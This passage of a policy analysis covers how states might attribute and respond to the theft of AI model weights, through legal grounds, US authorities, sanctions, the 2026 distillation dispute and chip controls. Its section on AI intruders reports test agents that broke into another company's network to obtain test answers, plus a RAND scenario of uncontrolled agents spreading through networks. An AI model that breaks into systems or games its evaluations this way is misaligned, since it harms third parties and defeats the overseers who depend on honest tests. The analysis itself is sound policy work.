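Rid and Buchanan favour publishing more evidence than intelligence agencies usually want to. Doing so makes the accusation more credible, lets outside researchers test and extend the findings, and helps other potential victims defend themselves. It can also disrupt the intruders. After the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for nearly 160. Such disruption is useful against a group that is still stealing,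 but does much less about weights it has already taken.

Publicity does the most harm when the evidence comes from inside the thief's network, because the thief can then find the spies' access and close it. After that, the victim can't see how the thief is using the model or where it keeps the copies. If the evidence came from a human source, that person could be imprisoned or killed.

Governments often ask the public to trust their findings about who carried out a cyber operation. On 7 October 2016, two US government bodies blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. Their statement contained no supporting evidence, as *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that only some official accusations mention evidence and that few say how confident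 the government is. The secrecy is understandable, but it leaves lasting doubts about how governments reach their findings, according to Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution*. A government can partly avoid these doubts by publishing technical traces that a private company could have found and showing intercepted communications only to close allies.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

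Two break-ins in July 2026 showed how AI agents complicate attribution. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into the company's network. Investigators used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoy activity, finishing in hours what would usually take days. They first had to change models, because the safeguards on commercial ones blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The investigators learned a great deal about how the break-in happened, but they didn't know which model had carried it out or who was running it.

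OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about one of its tests. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents under test had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in to find the answers to a test.

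The two companies solved the case quickly because the one responsible searched its own records and came forward, which a foreign spy agency would not have done. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the break-in, so investigators who reasoned from motive could easily have suspected criminals or a hostile state. If AI agents at a government laboratory broke in the same way, the state would probably be responsible. States answer for organs that exceed their instructions, although the drafters of that rule had human officials in mind.

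The other break-in, into Taiwanese government networks, was not resolved in this way. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream recovered the agents' complete workspace, but according to Lee it could not determine which model they had used. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that messages connected with the hacking tool were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. Dream described a Chinese-language operator but did not name a group. Taiwan's digital ministry referred only to an "overseas source", according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted in the same article, pointed out that a person must still have chosen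 the target and given the agents their objective.

Identifying the model would not have revealed who that person was. Knowing the model helps most when it runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can check its account records. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, for example, describes spying that Anthropic found on its own service in 2025. If intruders run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has such records. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse of their products.

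Stolen weights would give a thief the same privacy with a more capable model. They could also mislead investigators, who might first suspect the developer or one of its customers if they recognised the model in a later attack. Agents also leave fewer of the clues that human intruders do, since they can work at any hour and write in many languages. Both July cases suggest that agents may leave more technical evidence, but that evidence mostly concerns how the intrusion happened.

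### Deciding before the attacker is known

A RAND exercise shows how much can depend on who did it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025 and reported on that October. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who consider major security decisions for the president. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 participants. Of the 50 in total, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

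The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government doesn't know who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through networks around the world. The scenario is far more violent than a theft of weights, and nobody played the Chinese government. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs and reported themes from the discussions instead of counting votes. The exercise is therefore better evidence of which questions officials would ask than of what they would decide.

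In the first turn, every group debated who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and call for an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw these plans as incompatible, and said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

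They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Similarly, before it knows who stole the weights, a government could preserve the developer's logs, close the route the thief used and warn other laboratories.

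When the players learned in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, all four groups called for international cooperation, including with China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that was set up before any crisis. They also wanted ways to attack the agents, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and worried that other states might exploit the crisis. A government that had mobilised against China in the first week would have had to ask China for help a week later.

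## What international and domestic law allows

Even if the officials in the invented case become certain that a rival state took the weights, they may have no legal right to take countermeasures. International law allows a state to take these otherwise unlawful actions only in proportionate response to another state's unlawful act, and no treaty clearly forbids states from spying on each other. If the theft was lawful, the victim is mostly limited to responses that are lawful in themselves.

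### Whether stealing weights is unlawful

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017, is the nearest thing to a code on the subject. It contains 154 rules on cyber operations, written by a group of international lawyers convened by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The manual does not bind states. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, an entry in the CCDCOE's online legal toolkit, quotes Rule 32, under which spying does not in itself violate international law, but "the method by which it is carried out might do so".

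Under international law, the victim being a company makes little difference. As CCDCOE explains, the Tallinn experts saw no legal distinction between economic espionage and any other kind, and states disagree on whether TRIPS, the main treaty on intellectual property, protects trade secrets against foreign spies. The 2015 pledge between the United States and China on commercial hacking was political and not legally binding.

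The broadest argument against weight theft rests on sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and the computers on it. States disagree about how much interference violates it. According to an article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access is a violation, whatever its effects. On that view, hacking into a laboratory is enough to permit countermeasures. At the other extreme, Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, in 2018 rejected a specific sovereignty rule for cyber operations beyond the existing ban on intervention in another state's affairs. Later British governments have kept that position.

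The American position is close to the British one. CCDCOE quotes a 2016 statement by Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, that remote operations on another state's computers are not unlawful in themselves, especially when their effects are minimal, though he accepted that some might be unlawful. China treats sovereignty as binding in cyberspace and interprets it broadly, which would make it awkward for Beijing to defend hacking an American laboratory as lawful. But China has also urged caution about applying the law on the use of force to cyber operations, so it could reject both the accusation and the claimed right to respond.

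The United States could adopt the French view after a theft, but it would then be conceding that its own agencies' regular operations in foreign networks were unlawful too. Lawfare describes this as a balance between protection and freedom to operate, and argues that states with narrower positions are largely unprotected against AI threats.

A second argument is that the way the weights were stolen violated the victim's sovereignty. The Tallinn experts agreed that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage, and generally accepted that disabling equipment does too. Most of them also thought that an agent who spies while physically inside another country without its consent violates its sovereignty. A government would therefore have a stronger case if the thief crashed the developer's servers or sent an officer into the data centre, but a careful thief would avoid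 both. Even if there was some damage, the thief's government can reply that only the damage was unlawful, so the victim may respond to a few hours of server downtime but not to the loss of the model.

Most of the Tallinn experts held that copying is lawful however much harm it causes. A few thought that a serious enough loss could make the copying itself unlawful, and gave the theft of nuclear launch codes as an example. Their reasoning could well extend to the weights of a model that can find weaknesses in widely used encryption.

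The ban on intervention is less useful to the victim state. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on matters that a state is entitled to decide freely, and copying a file does not coerce anyone. If the thief later used the stolen model to shut down the victim's hospitals, that would be unlawful by almost any account, but the victim would then be responding to the attack on the hospitals, not to the theft.

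Under the standards the United States has published, a remote theft of model weights that has minimal effects on the victim's computers probably does not violate international law. If so, American agencies can also enter the thief's network to look for the weights, and perhaps delete a file there, without having to justify the operation as a countermeasure, as long as its effects are minimal.

### The legal grounds for a response

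Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as expelling diplomats or cancelling a summit. It needs no legal justification, so a state can use it whether or not the theft broke international law. It is limited mainly by the treaties that the state has signed.

Countermeasures must meet far more conditions, most of them from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which also contain the main rules on attribution. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state stop its unlawful act and repair the harm. It may not aim to punish, which rules out one of the two aims a government might have. The other aim, denying the thief the use of the weights, fits better but not perfectly. A thief that owed reparation would presumably have to destroy its copies, so deleting them achieves what the law would demand. A strict lawyer could object that a countermeasure is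 meant to pressure the other state to comply, while deletion gets the result without that state's compliance.

Before taking countermeasures, the victim must normally call on the thief to comply, announce its plans and offer to negotiate, except when it takes urgent steps to preserve its rights. In the invented case, two weeks' notice would reduce the total benefit by a sixteenth if the benefit arrives evenly, which is tolerable. The greater problem is that the thief would use the two weeks to hide more copies. Britain says that it need not always give notice, particularly where doing so would expose sensitive capabilities. The United States accepts that a prior demand is generally necessary, but holds that what counts as sufficient depends on the circumstances.

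Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, though they need not be of the same kind. Nobody has settled how to measure the injury from a stolen model, but two possible measures are the training cost and the time the thief saved. If the theft saved the thief eight months, an operation that set its laboratories back by about eight months would be easier to defend than one that set them back three years. As far as possible, the victim must choose measures that let the two states return to normal legal relations, and a temporary outage meets this condition better than destroying chips. The victim must also stop once the thief complies.

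The law on countermeasures excuses an otherwise unlawful act only against the state responsible for the original wrong. If the thief keeps a copy of the weights on a rented server in Germany, the victim can't use the theft to justify violating Germany's rights.

Necessity is a separate excuse that doesn't require anyone to have acted unlawfully, so it is attractive to a government that knows where the stolen copies are but not who put them there. A state may break an obligation only if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so does not seriously harm an essential interest of another state. A stolen model that might help with weapons research in a year is hardly an imminent peril. A state also can't plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation, and opposing lawyers would surely point out that officials had known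 for years how poorly the laboratories were protected.

Self-defence is the only one of these grounds that allows force without the UN Security Council's permission. Under the UN Charter it requires an armed attack, a term the International Court of Justice has reserved for the gravest uses of force, but the United States claims the right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force. Copying a file does not meet even the American standard, because it causes no injury or damage. Many states also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. A government could invoke this right if it had evidence that the thief was preparing a devastating attack with the stolen model, but possession of the model would not be enough.

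### Four responses tested

| Response | If the theft was lawful | If the theft was unlawful | If the accused state is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Usually lawful as retorsion | Lawful, and may breach some treaty duties as a countermeasure | Usually no liability |
| Deleting the stolen copies | Disputed: possibly lawful on the American and British view, unlawful on the French | Probably lawful if confined to the copies | Liability if the intrusion violated sovereignty |
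| Degrading a data centre by cyber means | Unlawful on most views | Possibly lawful if temporary, proportionate and short of force | Liability, and a right to respond |
| Physical strike | Unlawful | Unlawful unless there is an armed attack | Liability, and a right of self-defence |

Sanctions are the easiest response to justify under international law because states have no general right to trade with one another. An article in Just Security recommends using existing sanctions and export-control powers against Chinese companies that distil American models. Responding to distillation raises the same difficulty as responding to weight theft, because international law may not forbid the act. Trade restrictions can conflict with World Trade Organization commitments, although the organisation's treaties include a national security exception. Freezing a foreign central bank's reserves is more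 legally doubtful because state property has some immunity.

Deleting the stolen copies is the cyber operation with the best legal case, because it is closely tied to the injury and leaves the thief no worse off than before the theft. The case weakens if the operation also erases the thief's own research, or models it trained using the stolen one. In practice, the stolen weights would be hard to delete separately, since a thief that has fine-tuned them has mixed its own work into them.

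Whether a cyber operation against a data centre is lawful depends largely on what it does to the machines. States generally judge whether an operation amounts to force by its scale and effects. Physically destroying thousands of chips would probably count as force, which a countermeasure may never involve. It is less clear whether a temporary loss of service would count, and France does not rule out treating an operation without physical effects as force. If the data centre also runs a hospital system or a payment network, harm to those customers makes the operation harder to call proportionate and may violate human rights that no countermeasure can override.

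A missile strike on the same building could be justified only by an actual or imminent armed attack. In the closest precedent, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Iraq had not stolen the reactor, but a government bombing a building over stolen weights would need the same argument as Israel, that a rival's technology would later become intolerably dangerous.

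### When the accusation is wrong

According to the International Law Commission's commentary on its articles, a state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If it has misidentified the thief, it must stop and repair the damage, and the state it targeted may take countermeasures of its own.

The International Court of Justice dealt with uncertain attribution in the Oil Platforms case of 2003. The United States claimed self-defence for destroying Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the claim. A government that acts on a strong probability could therefore lose in court, although states can usually avoid the court's jurisdiction. Retorsion carries much less legal risk, because a government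 that expels an innocent state's diplomats owes that state at most an apology.

### Who can order a response in the United States

American law gives the president several ways to authorise an operation, which differ in who carries it out and whom the government must tell. The first is a military operation, carried out by Cyber Command. A federal statute, section 394 of Title 10, affirms that the defence secretary may conduct cyber operations abroad when properly authorised, including secret operations and those short of war. A classified 2018 presidential directive made it easier for the president to delegate approval. The Pentagon must tell the armed services committees of Congress about sensitive operations within 48 hours.

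The second is covert action, an operation to influence events abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must report it to the intelligence committees. The CIA normally carries out covert action. Military operations may also be secret, but Congress settled much of the boundary between the two in 2018 by classing clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which don't need a finding. Spying on the thief to find the copies doesn't need one either, since the covert action statute excludes operations whose main purpose is to gather intelligence.

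Congress gave Cyber Command a more specific mandate in section 1642 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. If Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against the American government or people in cyberspace, the president and the defence secretary may authorise proportionate action in foreign networks to disrupt, defeat and deter it. A single theft of weights fits this description poorly, because it may be over by the time anyone notices and it is doubtful whether copying is an "attack". A theft that was one of many Chinese intrusions into AI companies would fit better. The section does not cover theft by any other state, though the president could still use the general military authority.

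The fourth route is a court warrant. Since 2016, federal judges have been able to issue warrants for remote searches of computers whose location the user has concealed, and of hacked computers spread across many judicial districts. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used such warrants to delete Chinese-made malware from more than 4,200 American computers. A warrant would be useful if the thief had stored a copy of the weights on a server in Virginia, but it would give the FBI no authority over a government data centre known to be in Shanghai.

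An operation needs one of these routes even if it breaks no international rule, but using one does not make the operation lawful internationally. A physical strike also raises a dispute about war powers. Presidents have often ordered limited strikes without asking Congress first, and many members of Congress have objected.

### What changed in 2026

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March, promises to use the full range of defensive and offensive cyber operations and to impose heavier consequences for aggression. It also names intellectual property theft as one of the greatest threats to the world's economies. This suggests the government is more willing to respond to a theft of weights, but a strategy can't create legal authority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of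 the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy.

On 19 September President Trump announced an "AI Force" to look out for the bad side of AI, and compared it to the Space Force. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) noted that its tasks were unclear and that a new armed service would need an act of Congress. *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?* (Graham, 2026) also found few details about its mission or authority. The Super Intelligence Force, formed in October, is apparently the same idea under a new name. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal work on AI and reaching out to companies and the public. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its coordination could help agencies agree on a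 response, but the announcement gave it no power to order a cyber operation.

The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in November to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). Its natural tools are indictments and warrants. A separate military Cyber Force remains a proposal after an amendment to create one under the Army narrowly failed in the Senate in June (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*).

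### Why companies may not strike back

A developer may investigate its own network, lock out the intruder and ask a court to seize internet addresses the intruder uses, but it may not break into the thief's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes unauthorised access a crime and contains no exception for recovering stolen property, so a developer that hacked a server in another country to delete its own weights could face prosecution under the same law as the thief. Its staff would probably also be breaking that country's law.

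The usual argument for the ban is that companies are bad at identifying attackers and can't manage the consequences of retaliating. If Hugging Face had been allowed to strike back, it might have attacked the OpenAI server whose name its investigators found in July 2026. Private retaliation could also destroy a network that an intelligence agency was secretly monitoring. Supporters of a looser rule reply that the government has too few people to pursue every intruder, and that the company knows its own files best. These are reasonable arguments for letting companies help with an operation, but weak arguments for letting them decide to launch one against a nuclear power.

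Members of Congress have proposed changing the law. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which House members introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given companies a defence against prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the intrusion. They would have had to notify the FBI first. The bill, which never passed, barred them from destroying other people's information, so it might have let a developer delete its own stolen weights. A House bill introduced in August 2025 would revive letters of marque for use against foreign cybercriminals. These licences once allowed private ships to attack a government's enemies.

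The March strategy takes a similar approach, promising to "unleash the private sector" with incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks. IBTimes UK's *'Hack Back'* (2026) notes that it does not explicitly authorise companies to hack back, and Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, predicts that carrying it out will require changes to laws and regulations. By contrast, Lawfare reports that an executive order of June 2026 tells the attorney general to prioritise computer-crime cases against anyone who uses AI to enter or damage a computer illegally. That would include a laboratory that used its own AI agents to break into computers in pursuit of its stolen weights.

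Companies can still work for the government. The 1986 act exempts lawfully authorised activities of American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, an exemption that may also cover contractors acting for them. Bearman (2026), in *AI-Cyber Operations*, argues that government and industry need to build safeguards for the United States to lead in AI cyber operations. If a company hacks a foreign state on the government's instructions, the United States is responsible for the operation under international law, including any mistake about who stole the weights.

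### Japan's alternative

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law on active cyber defence that allows the police, and in some cases the military, to enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, though in an emergency they can act first and report afterwards. American military operations and covert actions need no comparable outside approval. While preparing the law, Japanese officials considered necessity as a possible legal basis for operations abroad, because it doesn't require proof that a foreign state was responsible. But the law is designed to stop attacks that threaten serious harm, so it would be difficult to apply to a server that merely stores stolen weights.

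## Public accusation, prosecution, sanctions and export controls

A government can respond to a theft of weights without entering anyone's computers, by publicly accusing the thief, prosecuting individuals, imposing sanctions or restricting exports. Most of these measures are retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, so a government can use them even if the theft broke no international law. Few of them reduce what the thief gains from the model.

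| Instrument | Proof required under American law | Time to take effect | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest or public accusation | None | Days | Punishment through embarrassment |
| Indictment | Probable cause to charge, proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Months to charge, often years to convict | Punishment of individuals |
| Blocking sanctions | A record that can survive a court challenge | Weeks to years | Punishment, plus denial if suppliers withdraw |
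| Entity List designation | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Weeks to years | Denial of American technology |
| General export controls | No finding about any thief | Months | Denial of computing power |

Blocking sanctions freeze any property the target has within American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with the target. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department to supply a company on its Entity List with controlled American technology, and the department often refuses. Officials can sign either order in a day, but they first have to assemble the evidence and win the president's agreement. That agreement may be harder to get if the president wants something else from the thief's government.

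### Indictments and the 2015 pledge

In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American nuclear, metals and solar companies. China denied the charges and suspended its participation in a joint working group on cyber issues. None of the five has stood trial.

An indictment like this makes foreign travel risky for the accused, though it doesn't recover what was stolen. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, reports that Italy extradited Xu Zewei to the United States after police arrested him while he was on holiday in Milan. American prosecutors accuse Xu of taking part in the mass hacking of Microsoft email servers in 2021. The extradition came about five years after that campaign, much longer than the eight-month response window in the invented case.

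The best evidence that pressure can reduce theft comes from 2015. In April, President Obama created a sanctions programme to punish cyberattacks, and in August officials told reporters they were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. On 25 September, Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage.

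The security company FireEye then looked at 72 groups that it suspected were based in China. It counted 60 network break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. However, the main decline began in mid-2014, a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed the decline partly to Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military and partly to public exposure and American pressure. Its figures don't show how much each cause contributed. They also cover only the break-ins that FireEye detected, so some of the decline could be due to intruders getting better at hiding.

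The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was violating the pledge. A month later prosecutors charged two men with hacking technology companies around the world in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Even if China kept the pledge, it would cover only some thefts of weights. It left both countries free to spy for national security, so a government that stole a model for its army or codebreakers could say it had not broken the pledge.

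Prosecution works better against an insider who is still in the country. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer charged in 2024, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while building ties with Chinese technology companies. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding meant to benefit a foreign government, but not that China had ordered the theft.

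The verdict came almost three years after the copying ended. A conviction that late may deter other employees, but it can't keep a model from a foreign buyer. An arrest could, if it came before the insider handed over the weights.

### Sanctions and trade talks

Security researchers gave the name Salt Typhoon to a group of Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone companies. The break-ins became public in late 2024. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan that it said was directly involved. In December 2025 the Financial Times, citing officials, reported that the Trump administration had also planned sanctions on the Ministry of State Security but had halted them to protect a trade truce with China.

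The administration also held off on additions to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). An interagency panel had approved listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times welcomed the delay as a "positive signal" in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The accounts of both shelved measures come from unnamed officials, but they agree on the reason. A lack of evidence does not seem to have been the obstacle in either case.

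The European Union has had its own cyber sanctions since 2019. It can freeze the assets of people and organisations behind attacks that significantly affect the EU or its members, and can ban those people from travelling to the EU. The factors it uses to judge whether an effect is significant include the loss of intellectual property and the nature of the commercial data taken, so the theft of a European developer's weights could well qualify.

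All 27 EU governments must agree to each sanctions listing, which takes time. Security companies exposed Cloud Hopper, a Chinese campaign against technology-service providers, in April 2017, but the EU did not sanction two Chinese men and one company over it until July 2020. Listing a person does not formally blame a state, however, so governments that disagree about China's responsibility can still agree on sanctions. Those listed can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, so the governments need some evidence that they are willing to show a judge.

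### The 2026 dispute over distillation

The closest real test of these measures is the American response to Chinese distillation, the training of models on other models' outputs. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been targets. Anthropic blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

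The government responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The administration promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible accountable. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a day later the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

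China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. They have a point, because American companies routinely distil their own models, and the dispute is over the use of fake accounts to get around the developers' terms. The developers are also awkward victims, because they trained their models on text scraped from the internet, often without asking.

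The protest had no visible effect on the largest campaign then under way. Uren (2026) recounts in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April, the day before the memorandum, and 5 June, six weeks after it.

In July Kratsios went further and accused a specific company, Moonshot, of covertly using Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites Dean Ball, who doubts that distillation explains the model's quality, even though he works at OpenAI and might be expected to favour the accusation.

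The most detailed accusation came in September, in an advisory from three American agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens "likely with Chinese government awareness". They stopped well short of blaming the state, and under the usual rules of state responsibility their claim would not justify countermeasures against China, because awareness does not amount to instruction or control. They advised developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

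The advisory also shows how easily a public accusation can lose credibility if it contains errors that the accused can point to. The agencies listed models that they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period. DeepSeek had published R1 in January 2025. Later versions of R1 and V3 may explain some of the mismatch, and the wider charge could still be right.

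Congress has moved more slowly than the executive. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would require the government to identify foreign distillers within 180 days and publish a list of them. Commerce officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, and the president could block their property but would not have to. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, and its sponsor later offered it as an amendment to a larger House bill. The act had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

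The bill's effects might be modest. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), predicts that the bill would require about five full-time staff and lead to penalties for "very few additional people and entities". Another bill, described in Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), would have a federal standards agency write guidance on such attacks.

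The measures the United States imposed in November concerned chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November imposes licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. On 24 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they were listed for suspected diversion of chips to China, which officials had been investigating since 2024. Nine months after the first public complaints, no company appears to have been sanctioned or listed for distillation itself.

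### Phased pressure and its critics

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, written before the April memorandum, proposed escalating penalties. The US government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they carried on, the president would declare a national emergency over the taking of AI capabilities, bar American cloud companies from renting them computers for training, and sanction the individuals and account brokers involved. The last step would be full blocking sanctions on the laboratories and penalties for foreign cloud companies that kept serving them. At each stage, the government would state what the laboratories had to do to have the pressure lifted.

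The argument for imposing penalties in stages is that the threat of further penalties gives the target a reason to stop. Just Security's later article supports the House bill's optional sanctions for the same reason: a president who can choose whether to impose them can use them to bargain for better behaviour.

Uren criticized the April memorandum, which resembled measures the United States had tried during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. Uren thought information sharing and a formal protest would do some good but would not stop laboratories with so much to gain. This criticism applies less to Just Security's phased plan, which would impose real consequences from the first stage, than to the administration's. Uren's July objection is a stronger argument against the phased plan. Uren saw penalties on particular companies as a promising deterrent, but they would threaten the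 whole trade relationship, and Uren doubted that Trump would take the risk.

So far the record supports Uren's view. Discretion gives a president bargaining power only if the other side expects him to use it, and Beijing has now seen reports that the president twice chose not to. A phased plan can survive one delay, but after several, the threats in its later stages are no longer believable.

The Entity List also has gaps. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the company has since released several strong models. Just Security notes that a listing doesn't cover computers rented abroad through intermediaries, and that some listed Chinese companies have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. The department had a rule that automatically extended listings to majority-owned subsidiaries, but suspended it until November 2026 as part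 of the trade truce.

Penalties would also burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers more closely, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models could face awkward legal questions. Hugging Face's investigators used one of those models, Z.AI's GLM 5.2, to analyse the July 2026 break-in.

### How weight theft would differ

A theft of weights would be easier to prosecute than distillation. Lawyers disagree about whether the model answers used in distillation can be trade secrets, and Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, says existing computer-crime and trade-secret laws are probably too weak for large distillation campaigns. Weights are secret files on private machines, so copying them fits both kinds of law much better. The 2015 sanctions programme also covers hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, so officials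 could use it without a new emergency order.

Coercion, though, would be harder after weight theft than after distillation. Distillation is ongoing, so a laboratory can stop it and the developer can see the suspicious accounts disappear. A thief that already has the weights keeps the benefit even if it stops stealing. The obvious demand is that the thief delete every copy, but no outsider could verify that it had. Sanctions that ended only on proof of deletion would therefore be permanent in practice, which would give the thief no reason to comply.

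The likely targets also differ. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and customers abroad, whereas an intelligence agency has few foreign assets to freeze. A more promising approach would be to threaten to cut off any company that uses the stolen model from dollars and American suppliers. A Chinese cloud company with customers in Europe might then refuse to run the weights. This would deny the thief some of the commercial benefit, although a spy agency could still use the model privately. Officials would also need a provenance test or other evidence to show which companies were using the model.

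### Export controls as denial

Of these measures, only export controls on chips restrict the computers a thief still needs to run the model. American companies design most of the best AI chips. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%.

There is some evidence that limits on computing power slow Chinese laboratories. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computers entirely. The new rule could also push Z.AI's next flagship model from its planned November release into 2027. These forecasts come from people familiar with the matter, and companies facing restrictions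 may exaggerate the harm. One source also attributed part of Z.AI's delay to developers' improved defences against distillation.

These examples mostly concern training, which a thief who has the weights can skip. According to Uren, DeepSeek failed to train its V4 model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei and went back to Nvidia's, but it uses Huawei chips to run the finished model. A thief could also run a stolen model on Huawei chips once its engineers had adapted the software. Chip controls are therefore likely to be less effective against weight theft than against distillation, because a distiller still has to train a model.

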